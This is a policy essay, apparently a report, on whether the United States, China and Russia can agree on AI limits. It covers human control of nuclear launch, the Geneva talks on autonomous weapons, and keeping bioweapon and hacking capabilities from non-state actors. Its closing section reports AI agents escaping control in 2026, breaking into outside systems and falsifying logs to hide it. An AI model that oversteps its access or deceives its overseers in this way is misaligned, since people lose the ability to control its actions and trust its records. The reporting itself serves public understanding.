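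China's resistance to three-way arms talks is a smaller obstacle than it looks. China refuses to negotiate reductions with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. That argument doesn't apply to who gives the order to launch, and China accepted human control in 2024 in talks with the United States alone. Beijing may still worry that any three-way nuclear talks would turn to numbers of weapons. It has some grounds for this, since the American delegate, explaining her country's nuclear votes in 2025, criticised China's build-up and urged other countries to press Beijing and Moscow into arms control.

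Russia seems the harder case. Its past opposition was to the wording itself.

A promise that nobody can verify may still affect what a government buys and how it trains its officers. If human control is official policy, an officer who writes the requirements for a new warning system can insist on a separate human check, and a lawyer can object to a contract that leaves it out. For "nuclear-adjacent systems" and other high-risk uses, the Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people use the software. These measures would turn the general principle of human control into requirements that engineers could implement.

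In December 2024 Congress used the annual defence act to make it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The act followed the Biden-Xi statement by only a few weeks, and American policy already favoured human control, so the statement probably did not cause it. But the act shows that the principle can get from a diplomatic text into the rules that officials work under. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether anything similar has happened in China or Russia.

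The United States and China have issued a joint statement about the launch decision, and the United States, Britain and France have made a commitment that covers more of the system. The three largest nuclear powers have no common text on AI in nuclear command, and outsiders cannot verify compliance with the existing promises. Russia could use the dialogue promised at Shenzhen to accept the 2024 US-China statement without revealing anything about its forces. A firmer agreement would require each government to publish its own rules, such as how many people must confirm a warning and whether at least one of them must work from data that no AI has processed.

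## Why do autonomous weapons divide the major powers?

Governments have little to gain from letting a program start a nuclear war, but an army can gain a lot from a drone that completes its attack after the enemy has jammed the pilot's signal. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed such weapons in Geneva for thirteen years. They have a shared description of the weapons and have until 2028 to draft a text about them, but they have not adopted any new rule that requires an army to give one up.

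### From informal meetings to an agreed text

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols, and each state chooses which protocols to join. A treaty on autonomous weapons made under the Convention would be a new protocol.

The parties took up the subject in 2013. Experts met informally for three years, and in 2016 the parties set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group soon split. By 2018, 26 states wanted a complete ban, according to campaigners quoted in Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"*. Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia led the resistance to formal negotiations. At the 2021 review conference, the parties agreed only to let the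 experts continue, without a concrete goal, according to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

Two years later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly urged states to negotiate a treaty by 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots* (2023) called the timeframe bold. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) records that the parties gave the experts a more definite job in November 2023. The experts were to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature.

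The wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, a code of conduct or a political declaration. This allowed Austria and the United States to work on the same draft for three years, although Austria wanted a treaty and the United States did not.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026 but did not publish it at the time, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026). Delegates described its contents at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

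The report characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems, something the American delegate said had "long eluded" the group. It affirms that international humanitarian law, the law on how armies may fight, applies to these weapons, and that complying with it requires human control and judgement. Under the report's approach, states would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law and regulate others. The report also lists ways to reduce risks such as bias, and says that nobody can pass accountability for an attack to a machine.

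The prohibitions add little, since the law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Earlier drafts went further. In August, the ICRC urged states not to weaken the draft's definition and named four paragraphs of prohibitions worth keeping (ICRC, 2026). Brazil later said the final version had diluted them.

Several of the points cut from the drafts would have applied to the earlier example of a drone sent to destroy armoured vehicles on a road. The drafts referred to predictability and reliability, so an army would have been expected to know roughly what the drone would attack and how often it would be wrong. They also referred to traceability, which would have helped investigators work out why the drone had hit a bus, if it did. Another provision concerned human approval for any important change to the mission or its targets, such as a switch from tanks to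 lorries. Norway said this provision was not ready in time.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the experts also removed ethical considerations and references to design and development, and blames Russia and the United States, among others. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* (2026) adds that the Russian and US delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike. The ICRC did not get the two bans it most wanted, on weapons with unpredictable effects and on weapons that target people.

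The American delegate said the group had lacked time to settle several open questions, such as when to review a modified weapon. Austria's delegate said a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Both accounts can be true, because reopening many paragraphs in the final week uses up time.

### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The totals barely change, but the list of opponents does.

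| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
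| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States voted for the UN resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but has voted against them since Trump returned to office. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine countries that abstained in October 2026. The country names for the first vote come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and those for the latest from The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

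The resolutions have kept their majority even as they have become more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked governments for their views and the Secretary-General for a report. In 2026 the First Committee called for negotiations.

Support shrinks once governments have to say what they would negotiate and where. Of the 163 states, about 100 backed binding rules within a short time, according to Khaama Press, which drew on Reuters. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in September that were ready to start negotiating on the experts' text. Seventy of them are parties to the Convention, which is a majority of its 128 parties but not a consensus.

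### The mandate of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, so delegates had to continue informally. The United States then proposed a five-year window to discuss non-binding guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding instrument within a year.

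At about half past four on the morning of 21 November, the parties settled on a mandate between the two.

The experts' mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead, according to The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’*. The work could be the same under either word, but a government that has agreed only to elaborate can later say it never promised to negotiate a treaty.

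The experts must decide by consensus, and they have two years, 2027 and 2028. The seven states wanted a shorter period, and the United States proposed a much longer one.

The mandate allows either a binding protocol or a voluntary code. The experts are also to recommend a legal form, including whether the instrument should become a protocol, A News reported. Since they make this recommendation by consensus too, one government that opposes binding rules can keep them out of it. The group could therefore finish a good draft in 2028 and still be unable to agree on whether it should be legally binding.

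### What each government wants

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that such weapons can reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. It also called the Convention the best forum and other forums counterproductive. Many governments that want a treaty agree that the Convention is the best forum, but Russia has a veto there.

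American officials have long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough if armies apply it properly. In September the American delegation asked for more work on how the rules apply, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not forbid autonomous weapons.

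The American argument has some force, because the law forbids an indiscriminate attack whether a gunner or a program carries it out, but it is weaker on responsibility. A commander is responsible for using force lawfully, yet the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. If the drone over the road destroys a bus two hours after launch, a prosecutor has to show that somebody should have foreseen it. The references to predictability and traceability would have made that easier to prove.

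China sounds more willing, but it would ban very little. Its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" in September, and RBC-Ukraine, summarising The Guardian, lists China among the states that backed or could accept a new protocol. But in papers it submitted to the experts in 2018 and 2022, China described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, runs without any human intervention from start to finish, cannot be switched off, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. A drone that its operator can recall lacks the third, so it would be allowed even if it chose its targets freely.

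China's definition covers only weapons that meet all five conditions. No military would want such a weapon, so China could sign a treaty on these terms without changing its plans. A French researcher quoted by The Straits Times calls China's position "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The ambiguity is mostly about whether China wants a treaty, since its definition is quite precise.

India voted against the 2023 resolution but was not among the opponents in 2026. It told the September meeting that states "inhabit different security realities" and that rules should not stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research. It wanted the experts to keep deliberating and to have time to compare how governments apply existing principles. Israel, which said less, praised the Convention as the right forum and stressed that the experts' report did not prejudge the nature of any outcome.

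The European Union has no common position on this because its members disagree. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belong to the group of seven states seeking a treaty. The positions of France and Germany are less clear. RBC-Ukraine's summary lists both, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among governments that preferred a non-binding agreement. In September, however, the French delegate said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, though France would accept something less. Germany asked only for a "meaningful instrument". By November France was promoting a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. France probably cared more about getting a result than about its legal form.

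The states seeking a treaty argue that armies are adopting these weapons faster than diplomats can discuss them, and that ten years of discussion is enough. Ireland said that another round of conceptual talks would run counter to current needs, and Mexico said that the disagreements were now clear enough to negotiate over. Brazil wanted a protocol under the Convention but warned that it would not wait indefinitely.

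### Declarations outside the treaty talks

Governments have also tried to agree on how armies should use AI for logistics and intelligence as well as weapons, but all the resulting texts are voluntary. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), and the United States wrote a separate Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

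| Text | States endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
| US-led Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | Not invited |
| REAIM principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No | No |

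The call to action from The Hague was general enough for both Washington and Beijing to accept. The Political Declaration is more practical. Its endorsers, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, agree to review whether new weapons are legal, test them, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is a stated commitment on the four-level scale, though nobody checks whether the endorsers keep it.

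China did not endorse the Seoul blueprint, and India endorsed neither of the first two REAIM texts. The United States did not endorse the A Coruña principles either, so the series no longer had the support of any of the three largest military powers. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine still endorsed the principles.

The General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against, according to the United Nations. China neither opposed it nor abstained. The Assembly decided only to hold informal exchanges in Geneva.

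### Why the division persists

Definitions cannot be the main obstacle to a law on autonomous weapons, although delegates blamed them for years. The experts agreed on a characterisation of these weapons in September 2026, and eleven weeks later the parties were as far apart as before on whether to make law. Definitions still matter, because if "autonomous" covers a missile-defence gun that fires by itself at incoming rockets, a ban would disarm ships that have carried such guns since the 1980s. They may also become the main obstacle again. The chair had to issue his own interpretation of the agreed wording, and China's five conditions show how much a government can still change what a ban would cover by defining which of these weapons are unacceptable.

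Software is hard to check. Two drones may differ only in a file that lets one attack without a signal from its pilot, and the owner can install that file the night before a battle. Even a strike may not show whether the drone attacked on its own. Burkhalter (2026) reported in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that in August the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that anyone had ever used an autonomous weapon. Activists say that armies have used them in Ukraine and elsewhere.

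Yet in the September debate, none of the major powers cited the difficulty of verifying compliance as its reason for resisting a treaty. In 1995, parties to the same Convention banned blinding laser weapons without providing for inspectors, and the United States, Russia and China have joined that protocol. Few of the lasers were in service at the time, and armies had other ways to stop enemy soldiers.

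Autonomous weapons are much more useful, as the war in Ukraine shows. Both sides jam the radio link between pilot and drone, so a drone that can fly the last few hundred metres by itself hits targets that others miss. RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly assign tasks to a group of drones instead of flying each one by hand. A few people can then do the work of many pilots, which matters to an army short of soldiers. Of the risks in the repeated game described earlier, this is the one where a country gains most by cheating, and the cheating is also hard to detect.

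Ukraine's position seems to contradict this explanation. Ukraine needs these weapons as badly as any country, yet LB.ua lists it among the states that supported or could accept a protocol. A protocol may not require it to give up much. Manufacturers told RBC-Ukraine that they expect a person to keep making the decision to strike, and a treaty might well allow a drone to complete an attack on a target that its pilot had picked. Supporting a protocol also puts diplomatic pressure on Russia, and the protocol would not restrict Ukraine until it came into force.

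Mistrust makes the military problem worse. If American generals doubt that Russia would obey a ban, they have to plan for Russian drones that violate it, and Russian generals can reason the same way about the United States. But mistrust does not fully explain what happened in Geneva, where the two governments had similar objections to a treaty and behaved differently. RBC-Ukraine reported that diplomats told The Guardian that Russia stalled on purpose, while the American delegation looked for a statement that everyone could accept. Russia has been fighting with such drones for years, and campaigners quoted by The Straits Times suspected that it wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of them.

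Countries' positions on autonomous weapons mostly reflect their wish to keep a useful weapon. This is why the United States, Russia and Israel oppose a ban, and why China is willing to ban only weapons it would not build.

### Progress or delay?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November 2026 mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed it as a significant step, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The mandate's wording partly supports these assessments. The experts had no concrete goal in 2021, had to produce elements of an instrument in 2023, and now have to produce the instrument itself. Russia did not block the new mandate, although it sees no need for new rules.

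The September text may be the better evidence of progress. The United States, Russia and China have all accepted this joint statement on human control of autonomous weapons, though they have no common text on AI in nuclear command, where none of them has much to lose. The new mandate adds a commitment to keep drafting, but not to refrain from anything.

Campaigners see the deal as a delay. One told Alabama Public Radio that it was a "nothing burger", and a delegate had earlier complained that the Americans were "kicking the can down the road". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse, according to InfoCom, a Greek news site.

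Delay also makes a ban harder to accept, because each year armies buy more of these systems and train soldiers around them. The two extra years would be useful if the major powers used them to settle what the September text left out. In September, the American delegation asked for time to work on some of these points, including the review of modified weapons. But Russia saw no case for new restrictions, and it will still have a veto in 2028.

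### A treaty without the major powers

The states that want a treaty can try other ways to get one. Under Article 8 of the Convention, a majority of the parties, now at least 65, can call a conference on a new protocol, open to all states. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 parties ready to negotiate in August, and the number had reached 70 by September. That was already enough to call a conference, and Panama suggested exploring the idea. But under the same article, the conference would adopt a protocol in the same manner as the Convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could attend and object again.

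A separate treaty, like the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, would avoid the veto, but diplomats doubted in 2021 that a ban would be much use if no state that made the weapons joined. Singapore said in September 2026 that a treaty could hardly be effective without the states that have the most advanced systems. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also warned against moving the talks elsewhere.

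The mine ban did influence some governments that never joined. The United States stayed outside the 1997 treaty but used almost no anti-personnel mines for decades afterwards, and exports of new mines nearly stopped. Then in 2024 it sent such mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia. The ban restrained outsiders and some members only while they felt little need for mines.

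Autonomous weapons would test a ban sooner, because armies want them now. A separate treaty without the United States or Russia could still stop arms companies in its member states from selling such weapons, and could stop American forces from keeping them at any base they had in Austria or Ireland. It would do much less to stop Russia from building autonomous drones at home and using them in Ukraine.

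## Can they agree to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals?

Unlike a ban on autonomous weapons, limits on misuse would not require armies to give anything up, and every government is a possible victim of misuse. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant in an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts, makes this case in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Zheng says the aim is to keep the most dangerous capabilities from third parties, so neither country has to hold back its own AI.

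The argument is stronger for biological weapons than for hacking. The major powers have formally given up biological weapons, but they all break into foreign networks and show no sign of stopping.

### How much AI helps a would-be attacker

To make a biological weapon, a group needs a dangerous organism, the skill to grow it and a way to spread it. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 apparently made nobody ill, because it used a harmless strain. AI might make up for missing knowledge, though it cannot supply the organism.

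In the main trial of this question, in the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of harmless tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. It assigned them at random to work with the internet alone or with AI models as well. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

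SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, later read the participants' exchanges with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This makes the result less reassuring. A more accurate model might help novices if bad advice was part of the reason they failed, though it wouldn't do much to make up for a lack of practical laboratory skill.

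Models have improved since then. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though the company judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its finding concerns people with money and training, whereas the trial studied beginners. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

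### Law that already applies

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026), including the United States, China and Russia. The Convention forbids anything relevant to it unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). A government that used AI to design a germ weapon would therefore already be breaking the Convention. For governments, the ban that Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council would largely repeat existing law.

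Terrorists do not sign treaties, so international law relies on governments to stop them. The Biological Weapons Convention obliges each party to prevent anyone on its territory from making biological weapons. In 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including those outside the Convention. It requires states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the related materials, equipment and technology. A committee reviews states' reports but has no inspectors. A separate convention on chemical weapons does have inspectors, who visit declared plants.

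None of these texts specifies what an AI developer must do. A government could argue that a model able to guide someone through making a weapon is "related" technology under Resolution 1540, and that states must therefore control it. But the resolution defines such technology by referring to existing treaties and national control lists, which were written mostly with pathogens, chemicals and equipment in mind. The Security Council could settle the question with a new resolution, if none of the five permanent members vetoed it.

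The major powers have a binding ban on biological weapons but no routine way to check whether anyone is complying. They have no agreed rule for AI models that could aid biological misuse.

### The proposal to verify the Convention with AI

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". The offer was surprising because the United States had ended the last negotiations on verification in 2001. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, called it "brilliant in itself", according to Responsible Statecraft, and suggested that governments negotiate it and write it into an agreement. China's response is less clear. The Chinese government has long called for a binding verification protocol and blamed the United States for blocking one, so it had little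 reason to welcome a vaguer substitute.

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, noted in early December that the administration had taken no further action since the speech. The United States submitted no working paper to the parties' meetings that month and held a lunchtime side event instead, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sharply critical account by a veteran of the Geneva meetings. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, listed ways AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He discussed verification last and did not connect it to AI.

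Russia made it harder even to discuss the idea. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reported that Russia repeated procedural objections from the previous two years and that the parties' annual meeting opened and closed on the same day.

An AI system would have had limited material anyway. Parties exchange voluntary reports each year, but according to *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* in Georgetown Security Studies Review, 74 of the 113 states that submitted reports restricted access to theirs. A program that read only the public reports would mostly scrutinise the more open governments. It might still notice that a laboratory had bought equipment for dangerous pathogens and stopped publishing, and a person could then ask why. The answer would be hard to judge, because much of that equipment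 can also make medicines.

The parties have since moved slowly towards more conventional verification. By February 2026 they broadly agreed that their 2027 review conference should set up a working group on verification. The United States wanted the group to cover only the Convention's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy their stocks, but many delegations resisted. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia and Iran, the two delegations that had objected to the direction of the draft at recent sessions, were also preparing to cooperate more closely.

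At the same session the United States proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that Tianjin University drew up with Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies. China replied that it had already softened "endorse" to "acknowledge" and would go no further. The guidelines are voluntary, and referring to them would not require either government to give up a weapon or reveal a secret. The two still could not easily agree to acknowledge a code that an American university helped write, so a shared interest in preventing bioterrorism clearly does not settle who gets the credit.

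Delegates had agreed on about 90 per cent of the draft by then, but under the consensus rule any one of them can still reject the whole draft. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes deep disagreement over states' right to restrict exports of biological materials and technology. The final session before the review conference was due to begin on 7 December.

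### Criminal hackers and government hackers

Governments value hacking far more than germ weapons. American officials accuse China of planting malicious software in power and water networks, where it could cause disruption in a war. Chinese officials have accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps China's national time. In the repeated game, each government gains a great deal by breaking into the other's systems, and the victim may not notice for years.

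In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary UN norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. All UN members have since endorsed them by consensus. Under the norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, and should cooperate against criminals and terrorists. They also should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its electricity grid, if doing so would breach their obligations under international law. That condition lets each government argue that its own operations are lawful, and the norms do not cover ordinary espionage.

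The rules on criminals are stricter. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime without a vote in December 2024. Its parties must outlaw acts such as breaking into computers and interfering with data, whether or not the hacker uses AI, and must help one another collect electronic evidence. China and Russia signed the convention in Hanoi in October 2025, along with Britain, France, the European Union and dozens of others. The United States and India did not sign at the ceremony. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

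Many Western governments were suspicious of this treaty from the start because Russia had proposed it. Human-rights groups and technology companies warned that governments could use its provisions on evidence to pursue critics abroad. The United States also has less need for the new treaty because it already belongs to an older European cybercrime convention, which Russia and China never joined.

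Even a treaty against criminals depends on governments wanting to catch them. In January 2022 Russian security officers arrested members of REvil, a gang that had extorted money from companies by locking their data, and said they had acted at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation soon collapsed. A gang that robs only foreigners does its host government little harm, and some of its members may be worth recruiting.

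AI has not made it easier to tell criminals from spies. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, and said with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind them. Beijing says it opposes all hacking. But if Anthropic was right, an American official who warned China about the attacks would have been warning the government responsible for them. A year later, according to The Straits Times, Bessent called the lead of American AI companies the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That is an argument for staying ahead of China rather than sharing defences with it.

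Governments have written a binding agreement against cybercrime, though the United States was not among its first signatories. They have also said they will limit their own hacking, but nobody verifies this commitment, and they regularly accuse one another of breaking it.

### What Washington and Beijing could share

After the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep non-state actors from obtaining powerful models (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). In September the governments agreed on a dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent said the talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US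 AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and China planned to share testing methods and open a line of communication for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The understanding that Bessent announced afterwards concerned military decisions, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that even this did not appear in any written statement. The two governments have planned a mechanism for dealing with misuse, but there is no public sign of a common text.

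Kyle Chan, in the Brookings collection, proposes an agreement with shared guidelines on what models should refuse to do, exchanges of information about people who try to misuse them, and an emergency line. Michael O'Hanlon adds checks on who orders synthetic DNA, and MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to compare their tests. These proposals differ a lot in how much sensitive knowledge they would reveal.

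| Proposal | What each side would share | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency line | News of an attack and its likely source | Little, unless the message shows how the sender traced it |
| Safeguards on models | Types of request that models should refuse | Little in outline, but exact filters would help people evade them |
| Screening of DNA orders | Rules for checking buyers and sequences | Little for known pathogens, more for newly designed ones |
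| Threat information | Suspects, methods and examples of misuse | Intelligence sources, users' private data and weak points in models |
| Common tests | Methods, questions and results | Specialist knowledge about weapons and network defences |

Shared tests are the most sensitive, because even the questions about biological weapons show which steps in making them are difficult. The two governments could instead agree on how to run a test and what counts as failing, while each writes its own questions. Each would then have to trust that the other's questions were hard enough.

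Sharing threat information also raises a political problem, because Washington and Beijing do not always agree on who is a terrorist. In 2020 Washington removed a Uyghur group from one of its terrorism lists, but Beijing still treats the group as a serious threat. An American official might willingly pass on the name of someone who had asked a model about nerve agents, but Chinese requests about the group's supposed members would put American officials in a difficult position.

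An emergency line would be much easier to accept. Chan describes an attacker who disguises an operation to look as if it came from the other country. A quick denial, with some technical evidence, could prevent retaliation against the wrong target.

Screening DNA orders is probably the best of these proposals. Many biology projects begin with an order for custom DNA, and the supplier can check the sequence against a list of dangerous ones and verify who the customer is. Some large suppliers, including Chinese companies, already do this voluntarily through an industry consortium. The United States recently imposed new rules on such orders, according to a Science report listed by Homeland Security News Wire.

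Suppliers need to tell each other when they refuse an order, because otherwise a buyer can keep trying until one of them makes a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 suppliers each catch 95 per cent of dangerous orders and that their mistakes are independent. A buyer who tries all of them has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting the order past at least one. If the first supplier to refuse warns the others, and they refuse too, the chance falls to 5 per cent. The warning would not need to include any biological information.

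AI makes the checks more necessary but also harder. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed some of them. The team worked with suppliers on a fix that caught most of the redesigned toxins, then placed its most sensitive data with an organisation that only lets vetted users see it. American and Chinese screeners could use a similar arrangement.

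MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue should avoid bargaining. Each government would explain what it does about a risk and then act for its own reasons, as both did when they affirmed human control of nuclear launches. MacCarthy and Schonander describe this as acting "in parallel", a phrase they credit to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. The approach suits an exchange on how to run tests, because a government benefits from better tests whatever its rival does. It suits safeguards less well, because of what Chan warns is "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive model in either country. Strict American safeguards achieve little if attackers can get the same answer from a Chinese model of similar ability. Each government's safety would then depend partly on what the other did, so some bargaining might be worthwhile.

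Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls the idea of an international agreement against AI-made biological weapons disconnected from reality. The dispute over the Tianjin guidelines supports this view of a new treaty. Lewis's objection is weaker against DNA screening, which companies in both countries already carry out without a treaty.

### Models that anyone can download

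Most safeguards depend on the developer running the model. The developer can then refuse requests, watch for suspicious accounts and close them. If it publishes the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, and users can run the model unmonitored on their own computers and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse.

A limit on publishing the weights of the most capable models would therefore be the most direct way to prevent misuse, but it would mainly affect China. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all Chinese models are open and that Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an indirect way to hold back its industry. Anthropic and other American companies that keep their best weights private would lose little. The limit would also bind American companies that publish weights, which the Trump administration's action plan encourages.

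American policy on access makes the bargain less attractive to China. Anthropic left Chinese institutions out of the programme that lets selected organisations use Mythos to repair their software, and refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The US government still restricts Mythos 5 to approved American users. China would give up open release while its banks and power companies still could not use the American models best able to find their weak points. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, says cooperation must not widen the technology gap between countries, a condition this bargain would not meet.

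A narrower rule might be possible for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from models' training data. The resulting models did about as well on other subjects and resisted extensive attempts to retrain them on the missing material. The method reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. The paper also tested it only on small models.

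Removing dangerous skills from a model would be much harder for hacking than for biology. Dangerous biology is a fairly small part of what a general-purpose model learns, but the skill of finding a flaw in a program is close to the skill of repairing one. A developer that removed it would have a worse programming assistant to sell.

The United States and China could ask developers to retrain a model as an attacker would, then test it for biological misuse, before publishing its weights. Developers would have to withhold or rework only the models that failed. OpenAI ran this kind of test on its own open-weight models in 2025 and decided to release them. Most Chinese releases would probably be unaffected at first, though that would change as models improved. Each government would also have to accept the other's test results, including results from questions the other would not share.

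## Can they agree on AI systems that escape human control?

The police can look for a criminal who misuses a model, but when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, the only culprit may be a company whose engineers thought the agent was still inside a test.

AI systems escaped human control several times in 2026. In July, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA, which cited Reuters. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. As far as the public record shows, the companies could still stop the agents once they noticed the activity, so these incidents fall short of the worst loss-of-control scenarios.

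In September the United States and China agreed to open a channel for warning each other about AI systems that escape human control. Some scientists consider slowing AI development a more reliable remedy, but neither country has agreed to do so.

### Containing systems and slowing them down

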